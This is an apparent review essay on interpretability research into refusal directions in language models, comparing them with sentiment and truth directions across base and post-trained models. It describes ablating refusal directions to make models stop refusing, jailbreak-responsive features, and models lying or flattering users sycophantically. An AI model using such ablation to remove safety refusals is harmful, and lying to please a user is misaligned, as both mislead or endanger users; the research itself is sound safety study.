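$$v \cdot \big(x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r\big) = v \cdot x \quad \text{if } v \cdot \hat r = 0$$

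Ablating $\hat r$ can change the activation along $v$ in later layers, even when the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose the activation is (4, 2), $v$ is (1, 0) and $\hat r$ is (0, 1), and the next layer adds the second entry to the first. Normally the first entry becomes 6. If we ablate $\hat r$ beforehand, the activation is (4, 0) and the first entry stays at 4, so the activation along $v$ is a third smaller than it would have been.

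Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, ablated one of the two, and tracked the cosine similarity between the activations and the other on 128 harmful instructions. It fell in the later layers, whichever direction they ablated. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions $v$ and $r$ meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' similarity to the other unchanged at every layer $l$ under consideration:

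$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(r)}, v\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(v)}, r\big)$$

They added a penalty for breaking this condition and searched for directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference in means and of all earlier directions. Several of these directions suppressed refusal much more than a random vector did, though the effect was weaker for directions found later. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the directions together worked better with each one added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no improvement.

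This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. The independence doesn't cover the last tenth of the layers, and it is only approximate in the rest because a penalty discourages interactions without ruling them out. The researchers also point out that they optimised every direction towards the same example replies, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

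### What safety fine-tuning adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what training changes. They trained a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters to refuse *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get a model to answer it. They then fitted a linear map, $x \mapsto Wx + b$, that predicts the activations after this training from those before it. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W - I$ describes the shift. Singular value decomposition breaks the shift into perpendicular directions of sizes $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the *effective rank* is the smallest number $k$ of directions that accounts for a chosen share $\tau$ of it:

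$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2\big)$$

If the sizes were 3, 1 and 1, their squares would be 9, 1 and 1. One direction would account for 9/11 = 82% of the shift and two for 91%, so the effective rank would be 1 at a threshold of 80% and 2 at 90%.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, the rank was still rising at the last layer. In the later layers, the largest direction predicted well whether the model would refuse. When the researchers removed layer 25's largest direction, the model completely lost its ability to refuse.

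The smaller directions responded to features of jailbreak prompts. One in layer 14 responded to words like "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. Another direction responded when a prompt combined "Imagine" with an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help". Removing it stopped the model from refusing jailbreaks of that type, but the model still refused other types. Suppressing most of the small directions together also reduced refusal, even when the largest direction was left in place.

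These small directions matter for refusal, but I hesitate to call them dimensions of refusal. They represent features of a request that the model uses as evidence about whether to refuse, much as it might use the word "horrible" as evidence that a review is negative.

The study also covers only what the extra training changed. The model had already been through safety training, so features it had before the extra training may not appear in the shift.

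### Directions that overlap

Both of these studies require their directions to be perpendicular. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*. They use a self-organizing map, a grid of points that gradually move to cover a cloud of data while neighbouring points stay close together. They fit a grid of 16 points to a model's activations on harmful prompts and subtract the average harmless activation from each point, which gives 16 directions. With a single point, the map settles close to the average of the data, and the method reduces to difference in means.

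Many of the 16 directions were moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the single direction. In all eight models, ablating two to seven of them suppressed refusal more than ablating the single direction. The gain was especially large on Llama-2-7B, where single-direction ablation had also worked poorly for Arditi and colleagues. But the comparison is uneven, because an automated search chose the best combination by testing hundreds of options on harmful prompts, while the single direction was selected only by layer. The map covers harmful prompts, so its points may reflect differences in topic as well as in how the model refuses.

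It is unclear how these sets of directions relate. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, extracts another set with a faster method and leaves comparing the methods to future work.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate difference in means for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. One category is *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a harmless request.

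In Gemma 2 9B, refusal directions for different categories of prompt typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were close to perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities above 0.95.

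Some of the spread may come from the topics of the requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Each set had the same topic and format and contained one prompt that a model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the two refusal directions had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. In the eleven-category study, the general safety direction had a similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions for unsupported and indeterminate requests. The categories and models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that unmatched prompts make kinds of refusal look less similar than they are.

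Joad and colleagues then steered with each direction on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. At full strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both halves. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. But when a model refuses almost everything, refusal rates can hardly differ between directions. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts, depending on the direction, and 38% to 82% of the benign ones. Some directions may just need a larger multiple to have the same effect. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen 7B, where it left refusal at about its original rate.

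The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, every refusal they classified cited the model's own limitations. With the general safety direction, every refusal cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Some highly ranked features recurred across categories, including ones for illicit content and policy violations. Others were specific to particular categories, such as harassment or requests to transcribe audio. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of shared features, which make the model refuse, and category-specific features,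 which shape what it says.

The overlap is real, but its size is uncertain. Any two categories shared at least 731 of their top 1,000 features in each layer tested, whereas two random selections from the 16,384 features would share about 61. The paper also reports that 878 to 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, which is impossible if any two of those lists share fewer than 878. Most categories also used the same pool of benign prompts, which tends to increase the overlap. The researchers read the features at the last token before the reply, when the model may already be set to refuse, whatever the reason.

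### Describing refusal and controlling it

Many directions can describe refusal, even though one is enough to control it. Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and the model refuses whenever they add up to more than 5. Harmless requests lie at (0, 0), dangerous ones at (6, 0) and unanswerable ones at (0, 6). The differences in means from harmless requests are then (6, 0) for danger and (0, 6) for unanswerability, which are perpendicular. Adding either one to a harmless request's activations brings the sum to 6, so the model refuses.

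Ablating the danger direction (1, 0) moves dangerous requests to (0, 0), where the model answers them, but leaves unanswerable requests at (0, 6), where the model still refuses them. Ablating the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves the two groups to (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Each group's coordinates now sum to 0, so the model answers everything. In this example, one direction controls all refusal, but describing the requests takes two, because dangerous and unanswerable requests have the same position along the diagonal.

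In one study, ablating any single direction left some refusals in place. Ablating a direction computed from safety prompts nearly eliminated refusals in several safety categories, but models still refused 11% to 49% of the prompts in the four categories unrelated to safety. In Gemma, ablating the direction for any one category removed at most 14% of refusals across a mixed test set. Ablating a direction computed from short, clearly refused questions in many categories removed 96% of safety-related refusals on average, but only 35% of the others.

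The evidence for a common component is also weaker than the main results suggest. The main results report that a direction built from equal shares of all 11 categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals, but the detailed results show that those figures come from other ways of choosing prompts. The equal-share directions removed an average of 27% to 46% of refusals.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. It defines *steering dimensionality* as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably produces a behaviour when added and suppresses it when ablated, with little improvement from using more. For refusals of harmful requests, this number was 1 in both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Several different directions worked about equally well,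 which fits the findings on cones. For refusals in general, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything, even five dimensions were not enough. However, the researchers computed the directions for harmful requests from prompts and those for general refusals from written replies, which may explain some of the difference.

Counting the dimensions needed to describe activations gives higher numbers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that accounting for 80% of the variance in activations requires substantially more dimensions for over-refused requests than for harmful refused requests. That variance includes every difference between the requests, and much of it may have no effect on whether the model refuses.

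As with sentiment, one direction is often enough to switch safety refusals on or off. But it would be wrong to infer from sentiment that refusal has only one direction, or that the direction for one kind of refusal can be used to remove the others.

### Whether sentiment has had the same scrutiny

Researchers have searched for refusal and sentiment directions in different ways, so their results don't show that refusal is more complex. Tigges and colleagues looked for extra dimensions of sentiment, and allowing two or three made their results on real reviews worse. They were testing whether several dimensions fitted to one template would work better together than one. The gradient search for refusal tested whether other directions could also control refusal on their own. A concept can gain nothing from extra dimensions in the first test and still have many directions that work alone. Sentiment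 may have such directions, since ablating its known direction left about a quarter of the above-chance accuracy on short reviews.

The two sets of categories also differ in kind. Du and colleagues compared sentiment across tones and audiences, which are matters of style, whereas the eleven categories of refusal differ in the reason for refusing. A closer equivalent for sentiment would separate texts by why they are negative, for example because the writer is angry, sad or bored. Researchers have found extra dimensions in other proxy concepts when they have looked for them, including a two-dimensional subspace for truth and a plane of valence and arousal for emotion.

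Training may also affect the number of refusal directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 and linked its concentrated refusal direction to training examples whose refusals begin the same way. More varied openings could spread the changes from training over more dimensions and make refusal harder to ablate. If this holds in other models, the number of directions depends partly on how developers write their training data. Sentiment has no obvious equivalent to these stock openings, because base models learn it from ordinary text.

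Wollschläger and colleagues note that their search can be applied to other concepts by changing its target replies. Running it on sentiment, in the same models and with the same success threshold, would show whether the contrast with refusal comes from the concepts themselves or from how much effort researchers have put into studying each.

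## Truthfulness and refusal before and after post-training

Truthfulness and refusal are easier to compare fairly than sentiment and refusal, because one study measured truthfulness and refusal in the same models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used difference in means to find a direction for each concept, then compared base models with their post-trained versions. (The sentiment study by Du, Shi and colleagues is separate work.) Models learn facts while learning to predict text, but they mostly learn to refuse during post-training. If post-training changes the refusal direction but not the truth direction, findings about truth in a base model are a poor guide to refusal in a chat model.

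### Truth directions carry over

Most of the tests use three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's fully post-trained Instruct model, and a model from the Tülu 3 project that has had only supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies). To find a truth direction in each model, Du and colleagues took layer 12 activations at the last token of true and false statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar subjects. The three models' truth directions had high cosine similarity.

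They then trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. On statements about cities, the base model's probe classified 95.91% of the Instruct model's activations correctly, against 94.65% for the Instruct model's own probe. Across the six sets, the base probe did between 2.3 points worse and 3.8 points better than the Instruct model's own. On cities, the base probe did much better on the Instruct model than on the base model, where it scored 81.06%. Post-training seems to have separated true and false statements about cities more clearly without moving the boundary between them.

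Steering with the truth direction, to make a model label false statements as true or the reverse, also carried over. If $P$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" on false statements, and $\tilde P$ is the same quantity after steering, the effect is:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

If steering raised this quantity from −0.8 to 0.82, the effect would be 1.62/1.8 = 0.90. In the Instruct model, the base direction had an effect of 0.90 on cities, and the Instruct model's own direction had an effect of 0.88. The two effects differed by at most 0.04 on every set. Mistral-7B gave similar results, with effects of 0.69 and 0.67 on cities.

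The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether four labelled examples came before each statement when the researchers computed the direction. If they did, the direction could partly reflect whether the model was about to output "TRUE" or "FALSE".

### Refusal directions mostly do not

Du and colleagues used the procedure of Arditi and colleagues to find refusal directions. The base Llama model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained models. Du and colleagues then tested whether the base direction could still control refusal in post-trained models, including small Qwen and mid-sized Gemma chat models.

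The table gives the share of responses that contained a refusal phrase near the start. Its last column gives the base direction's effect as a fraction of the effect of the model's own direction, $(E_{\text{base}} - E_0)/(E_{\text{own}} - E_0)$, where $E_0$ is the refusal rate without intervention and $E_{\text{base}}$ and $E_{\text{own}}$ are the rates when intervening with each direction.

| Post-trained model | Intervention | None | Own direction | Base direction | Base effect as share of own |
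|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Ablation, harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 3% |
| | Addition, harmless prompts | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Tülu | Ablation, harmful prompts | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0% |
| | Addition, harmless prompts | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 85% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | Ablation, harmful prompts | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 89% |
| | Addition, harmless prompts | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 37% |
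| Gemma-2-9B chat | Ablation, harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 11% |
| | Addition, harmless prompts | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 10% |

The base direction had almost no effect in Llama Instruct and Gemma. But adding it made the Tülu model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, and ablating it in Qwen removed most refusals. Du and colleagues discuss the Tülu exception but count Qwen among the failures, which fits the result of adding the direction better than the result of ablating it.

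They suggest that the Tülu model may be more inclined to refuse, and that preference optimisation in Instruct's training may have reduced this tendency. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation, though, because Meta did not build Instruct from the Tülu model. The two share a base model but also differ in training data and developer. Even so, the Tülu direction worked fairly well in Instruct. Adding it raised refusal of harmless prompts to 0.98, and ablating it lowered refusal of harmful ones to 0.36.

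Du and colleagues report no refusal test for Mistral and don't explain why. They may have left it out because Mistral has little refusal to remove. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complies with about 70% of harmful requests.

### Base models also refuse

A direction in a base model can be a refusal direction only if the base model refuses. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that base models do refuse, although Arditi and colleagues had described refusal as something models learn only in fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused about 3% of harmless requests. Phrase matching may miss some of the base models' refusals,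 because base models use stock phrases less consistently.

In Qwen and Gemma, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base model. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and ablating it almost eliminated their refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

The results were different for LLaMA 1. Its base model often refused with statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Ablation did not work in the base model. In Vicuna, it worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with the base model's.

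The difference may come from the training data. Developers trained Qwen and Gemma after the release of ChatGPT, so their data may contain ChatGPT's refusals, whereas LLaMA 1's web data predates that release. Commenters on the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text from its training data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model tested here, included instructions and synthetic text. These "base" models may therefore have learned something about being an assistant before post-training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, another model trained on older data, refused 13%.

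The two studies used the same Qwen and Gemma models, but Kissane and colleagues mainly moved directions from chat models to base models, while Du and colleagues mainly moved them from base models to chat models. Transfer from chat to base can work while transfer from base to chat fails, even if both models use the same mechanism.

Suppose activations have two entries and both models refuse whenever the first entry exceeds 2. The second entry reflects the topic of the request. Harmless requests lie at (0, 0) in both models. Harmful requests lie at (1, 5) in the base model, which usually answers them, and at (5, 1) in the chat model, which refuses. Because harmless requests lie at (0, 0), these two points are also the differences in means, and their cosine similarity is only 10/26 = 0.38.

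Adding the chat direction to a harmless request in the base model gives (5, 1), so the base model refuses. Adding the base direction to a harmless request in the chat model gives (1, 5), so the chat model answers. Ablating the base direction from harmful requests in the chat model gives:

$$(5,1) - \frac{10}{26}(1,5) \approx (4.6,\,-0.9)$$

The first entry is still well above 2, so the chat model still refuses. In this example, post-training changed how far harmful requests move along the refusal axis but left the axis unchanged.

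Something like this may be happening in Llama. Its base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts in Du and colleagues' test, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts mostly came from requests it would have answered. Ablating the base refusal direction in the base model lowered refusal only from 21% to 17%, although adding it raised refusal of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. By contrast, the base truth direction had an effect of 0.83 in the same model on the cities dataset. Part of the gap between truth and refusal therefore exists before any transfer, because the study starts with a good truth direction and a doubtful refusal direction.

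### Prompts, tokens and coordinates

The prompts also differed between the two concepts. For truth, all the models received the same plain statements. For refusal, the Llama Instruct model received instructions in its official chat template, while the base model received them between the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". The best refusal direction came from the fourth-to-last token in the base model and from the last token in the Instruct model. These differences in template and token could lower the similarity between the two directions even if post-training had changed nothing.

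The prompt format can't account for every failure. Ablating the base direction worked best in Qwen, whose base model could use the chat model's template. Gemma's base and chat templates were also nearly the same, but its base direction still had little effect. Within each model, the base and chat directions came from the same layer and the last token.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) removed the difference in format by giving base and post-trained models identical text without a chat template. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The difference-in-means direction rotated by 24.2° between base Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version (a cosine similarity of about 0.91). A probe trained on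 the base model had an AUROC of 0.908 on that model and 0.925 on the Instruct model.

These are the same two models in which Du and colleagues found very low similarity. The studies also differ in their requests, the tokens they used and how they scaled the activations, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Tsatsos measured no refusals and ran no interventions, so the result concerns the distinction between safe and unsafe requests, not how the model acts on it. But it shows that a harmful–harmless contrast can survive post-training nearly as well as a truth direction.

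Cosine similarity can also mislead when activations vary far more along some directions than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested truth probes across many kinds of statement. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it explained 98%. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, the weighted similarity is:

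$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

Two probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) can rank most texts in much the same order even though their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8. This happens, for example, if the two entries of the activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, which gives a weighted similarity of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. Du and colleagues' interventions are therefore better evidence than their cosine similarities.

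Even the interventions assume that both models use the same coordinates. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this assumption by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's on the same unlabelled prompts, then using it to transfer directions between 11 instruction-tuned models. With a map fitted to ordinary questions, the transferred refusal direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%.

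Armstrong and colleagues also transferred a sentiment probe and a direction that picks correct answers on TruthfulQA between base and instruction-tuned models. These recovered 93% to 101% of the target's own performance, provided that the data used to fit the map between the models included prompts from the relevant task. A similar test with refusal would help show whether post-training replaces the base model's direction or only moves it. The map would have to be fitted to ordinary text, though, because one fitted to harmful and harmless prompts would nearly reproduce the Instruct model's own averages for those prompts, and the test could then succeed even if the base model's refusal mechanism contributed nothing.

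### The training method matters

Different post-training methods can produce different refusal directions from the same base model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. One used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, another added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and the third used preference optimisation.

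On a test of harmful requests that included several kinds of jailbreak, the base Llama model gave an unsafe reply 65.5% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 34.3%, fine-tuning with reasoning to 6.7% and preference optimisation to 1.2%. The model with ordinary fine-tuning was the least safe of the three trained models, but it also refused benign requests most often, at 59.6%, compared with 34.4% for the preference-trained model.

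In all three model families, each post-training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimisation stayed closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning, and in Gemma's late layers they still had a cosine similarity of 0.72. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these differences overall, because directions computed from resampled prompts mostly had similarities above 0.9, although some in Qwen's earlier layers fell to 0.7 or 0.8.

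Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training objective, but the training data also differed. Preference optimisation needs paired replies, so the models trained with it used 11,179 prompts, while the others used 20,000. The comparison between fine-tuning with and without reasoning is better controlled because both used the same prompts.

The effect of steering also depended on the training method. In Gemma, adding the refusal direction in the layers where it was largest reduced the jailbreak success rate from 36.0% to 17.2% after training with reasoning, but only from 43.2% to 35.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Steering made little difference after preference optimisation, where only 3.2% of jailbreaks succeeded without it.

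These results make the Tülu exception less surprising, since Tülu and Meta's Instruct model were post-trained differently. They also limit what anyone can conclude from one pair of models. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run would give clearer evidence, as does the work on moral and refusal directions in OLMo-3, covered later under moral judgement.

### When truth directions change

Truth directions are not equally stable in every setting. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better across datasets when they trained them on both statements and their opposites. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained why by describing truth with two dimensions. A general direction $t_G$ separates true statements from false ones, while a second direction $t_P$ reverses when a statement is negated. If $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one,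 and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, the activation is approximately:

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic. The difference in means points along $t_G + t_P$ for affirmative statements and along $t_G - t_P$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2), a probe trained on affirmative statements uses the direction (1, 2). Relative to the topic average, a true negated statement lies at (1, −2), which scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe labels it false. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves the general direction $t_G$.

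Du and colleagues used six datasets for their transfer tests, none of which consists of negated statements. The tests therefore mainly show that post-training preserves the combination $t_G + t_P$. They don't show whether it preserves $t_G$ and $t_P$ separately.

The prompt also affects how well a probe transfers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred poorly to factual statements when the statements appeared alone. When the prompt told the model to assess whether the statements were true, the same kind of probe scored an AUROC of 0.96 on the factual statements.

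A larger change happens when the prompt tells a model to lie. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed separate truth directions for honest and lying prompts at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two directions were roughly parallel once true and false statements had separated, then rotated until they were perpendicular in the middle layers and nearly opposite by the later layers. A probe fitted to a late layer on honest prompts would therefore tend to label true statements false when the model was lying. The pattern held for many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie.

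A similar rotation occurred when the prompt told the model to agree with a user's false claim, and in a spatial task where the model had to swap left and right to answer from another person's viewpoint. Rotation alone therefore doesn't show that the model is lying. When the model gave wrong answers because it didn't know the facts, true and false statements separated less clearly and no single direction described them well.

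Yang and colleagues looked for the components responsible for the rotation by patching attention heads, which move information between tokens. They replaced the output of selected heads during honest runs with those heads' average output during lying runs. Patching only a few heads in the middle layers produced most of the shift towards lying and also increased the rotation. Patching random heads had almost no effect on either. They note that this suggests a common cause but does not establish that the rotation itself makes the model lie.

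The truth test closest to refusal is whether a model asserts what it represents as true. Ying and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to match the user's, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on fictional, logical, factual and definitional truth detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. The directions for sycophantic lying and ordinary truth were also less similar in the chat models than in the base models.

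So post-training can change how truth relates to behaviour even if the direction for plain facts stays the same. The contrast Du and colleagues found between truth and refusal may arise as much because truth is a property of a statement and refusal is a behaviour as because of the concepts themselves. Harmfulness is a property of a request, so it would be a closer match for truth, and Tsatsos found that the harmfulness direction turned only moderately between the two Llama models. Sycophantic lying would be a closer match for refusal, and post-training does seem to change it. Testing truth, harmfulness, sycophantic lying and refusal in the same models, with the same prompt format and tokens, would separate the two explanations.

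## Harmfulness and refusal: two concepts measured with one contrast

To compare harmfulness with refusal, researchers need to measure them separately, but the usual method doesn't do this. It takes the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, which some researchers call a refusal direction and others call a harmfulness direction. A finding about one concept can therefore be mistaken for a finding about the other.

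### One contrast, two names

Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction", for example in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post about their work. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows them, with 450 prompts of each kind. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, do the same calculation but call the result a "harmfulness direction". For the method, they cite Arditi and colleagues and *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025), which both call it a "refusal direction".

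Other researchers sort prompts by whether the model refuses them. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) subtract the average activation on prompts that the model answered from the average on prompts that it refused. They also call the result a refusal direction and attribute the method to Arditi and colleagues, although the contrast is different.

The table shows how each kind of request is used in the two contrasts. A plus means the request is included in the first average, and a minus means it is included in the average being subtracted.

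| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Harmful − harmless: plus<br>Refused − answered: plus | Harmful − harmless: plus<br>Refused − answered: minus |
| **Harmless request** | Harmful − harmless: minus<br>Refused − answered: plus | Harmful − harmless: minus<br>Refused − answered: minus |

Comparing harmful with harmless requests differs from comparing refused with answered requests only when the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested rarely did either.

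Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector $h$ to the activation and that refusal adds a vector $r$. If the model refuses a share $p$ of harmful requests and a share $q$ of harmless ones, the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests is:

$$h + (p - q)\,r$$

With $p$ = 0.98 and $q$ = 0.02, this is $h + 0.96\,r$. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the difference between refused and answered requests is $0.96\,h + r$. Even if $h$ and $r$ are perpendicular and equally long, these two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.999, and the name "harmfulness" fits them no better than "refusal" does.

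The mixture changes when the model refuses less reliably. In languages with little training data, the models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, the two contrasts would give $h + 0.34\,r$ and $0.43\,h + r$, with a similarity of only 0.67. A researcher who applies the same method to several models or languages may therefore measure somewhat different things in each.

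Comparing requests within one row or column of the table would separate the concepts better. For example, refused harmful requests differ from answered harmful requests in refusal, while answered harmful requests differ from answered harmless ones in harmfulness. These comparisons are still imperfect, because a model is likely to refuse the more blatant requests.

### The same contrast at two tokens

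Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, kept the usual contrast but changed where they recorded the activations. In chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens that follow the instruction, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

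At each of the two tokens, they found the average activation for refused harmful instructions and the average for answered harmless ones. They then took harmful instructions that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked which average each was closer to.

At the end of the instruction, the exceptions (harmful instructions that were answered and harmless ones that were refused) grouped by harmfulness, so the answered harmful instructions were closer to the refused harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, the exceptions grouped by behaviour, and the same instructions were closer to the answered harmless ones. Tests of neighbouring tokens showed that both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the instruction.

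Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. A model that misjudges a harmful request as harmless will answer it and also represent it like a harmless one. The activations would then group by behaviour even if they encoded only a judgement of harm, so the researchers also needed causal evidence.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the instruction, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. This is low, but still above the chance level for 4,096 dimensions, which is about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$.

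Low similarity between directions from different tokens is also weak evidence that they represent different concepts, because a model may represent one concept differently at different tokens. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) computed directions from both prompts and replies. In layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the similarity between the prompt and reply directions was 0.19 for harmfulness and 0.10 for refusal. Two directions that researchers give the same name can therefore have a similarity of only 0.1, although the prompt and reply directions also came from different contrasts, which may partly explain the low values.

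### The reply-inversion task

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't show what the directions represent. One might make a harmless request register as harmful, while the other might only make the words of a refusal more likely. Zhao and colleagues designed the *reply-inversion task* to tell these apart. It has three steps:

1. Put the request into a new prompt that says what the user wants, such as to make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
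2. Check the reply without steering. It should be "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a dangerous request.
3. Steer with each direction and see whether the reply changes.

Normally, a model refuses a harmful request and answers a harmless one, and the answer may begin with a word like "Certainly". The task reverses this, so the correct reply is "Certainly" to a harmful request and "No", which resembles a refusal, to a harmless one. A direction that makes a request register as more harmful should therefore push the reply towards "Certainly", while one that promotes refusal words should push it towards "No".

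Zhao and colleagues report the following pattern:

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

For harmful requests, adding the refusal direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that increased the apparent harm should have kept it at "Certainly". The harmless requests are less informative because the reply stayed at "No", as it would have if the direction had no effect.

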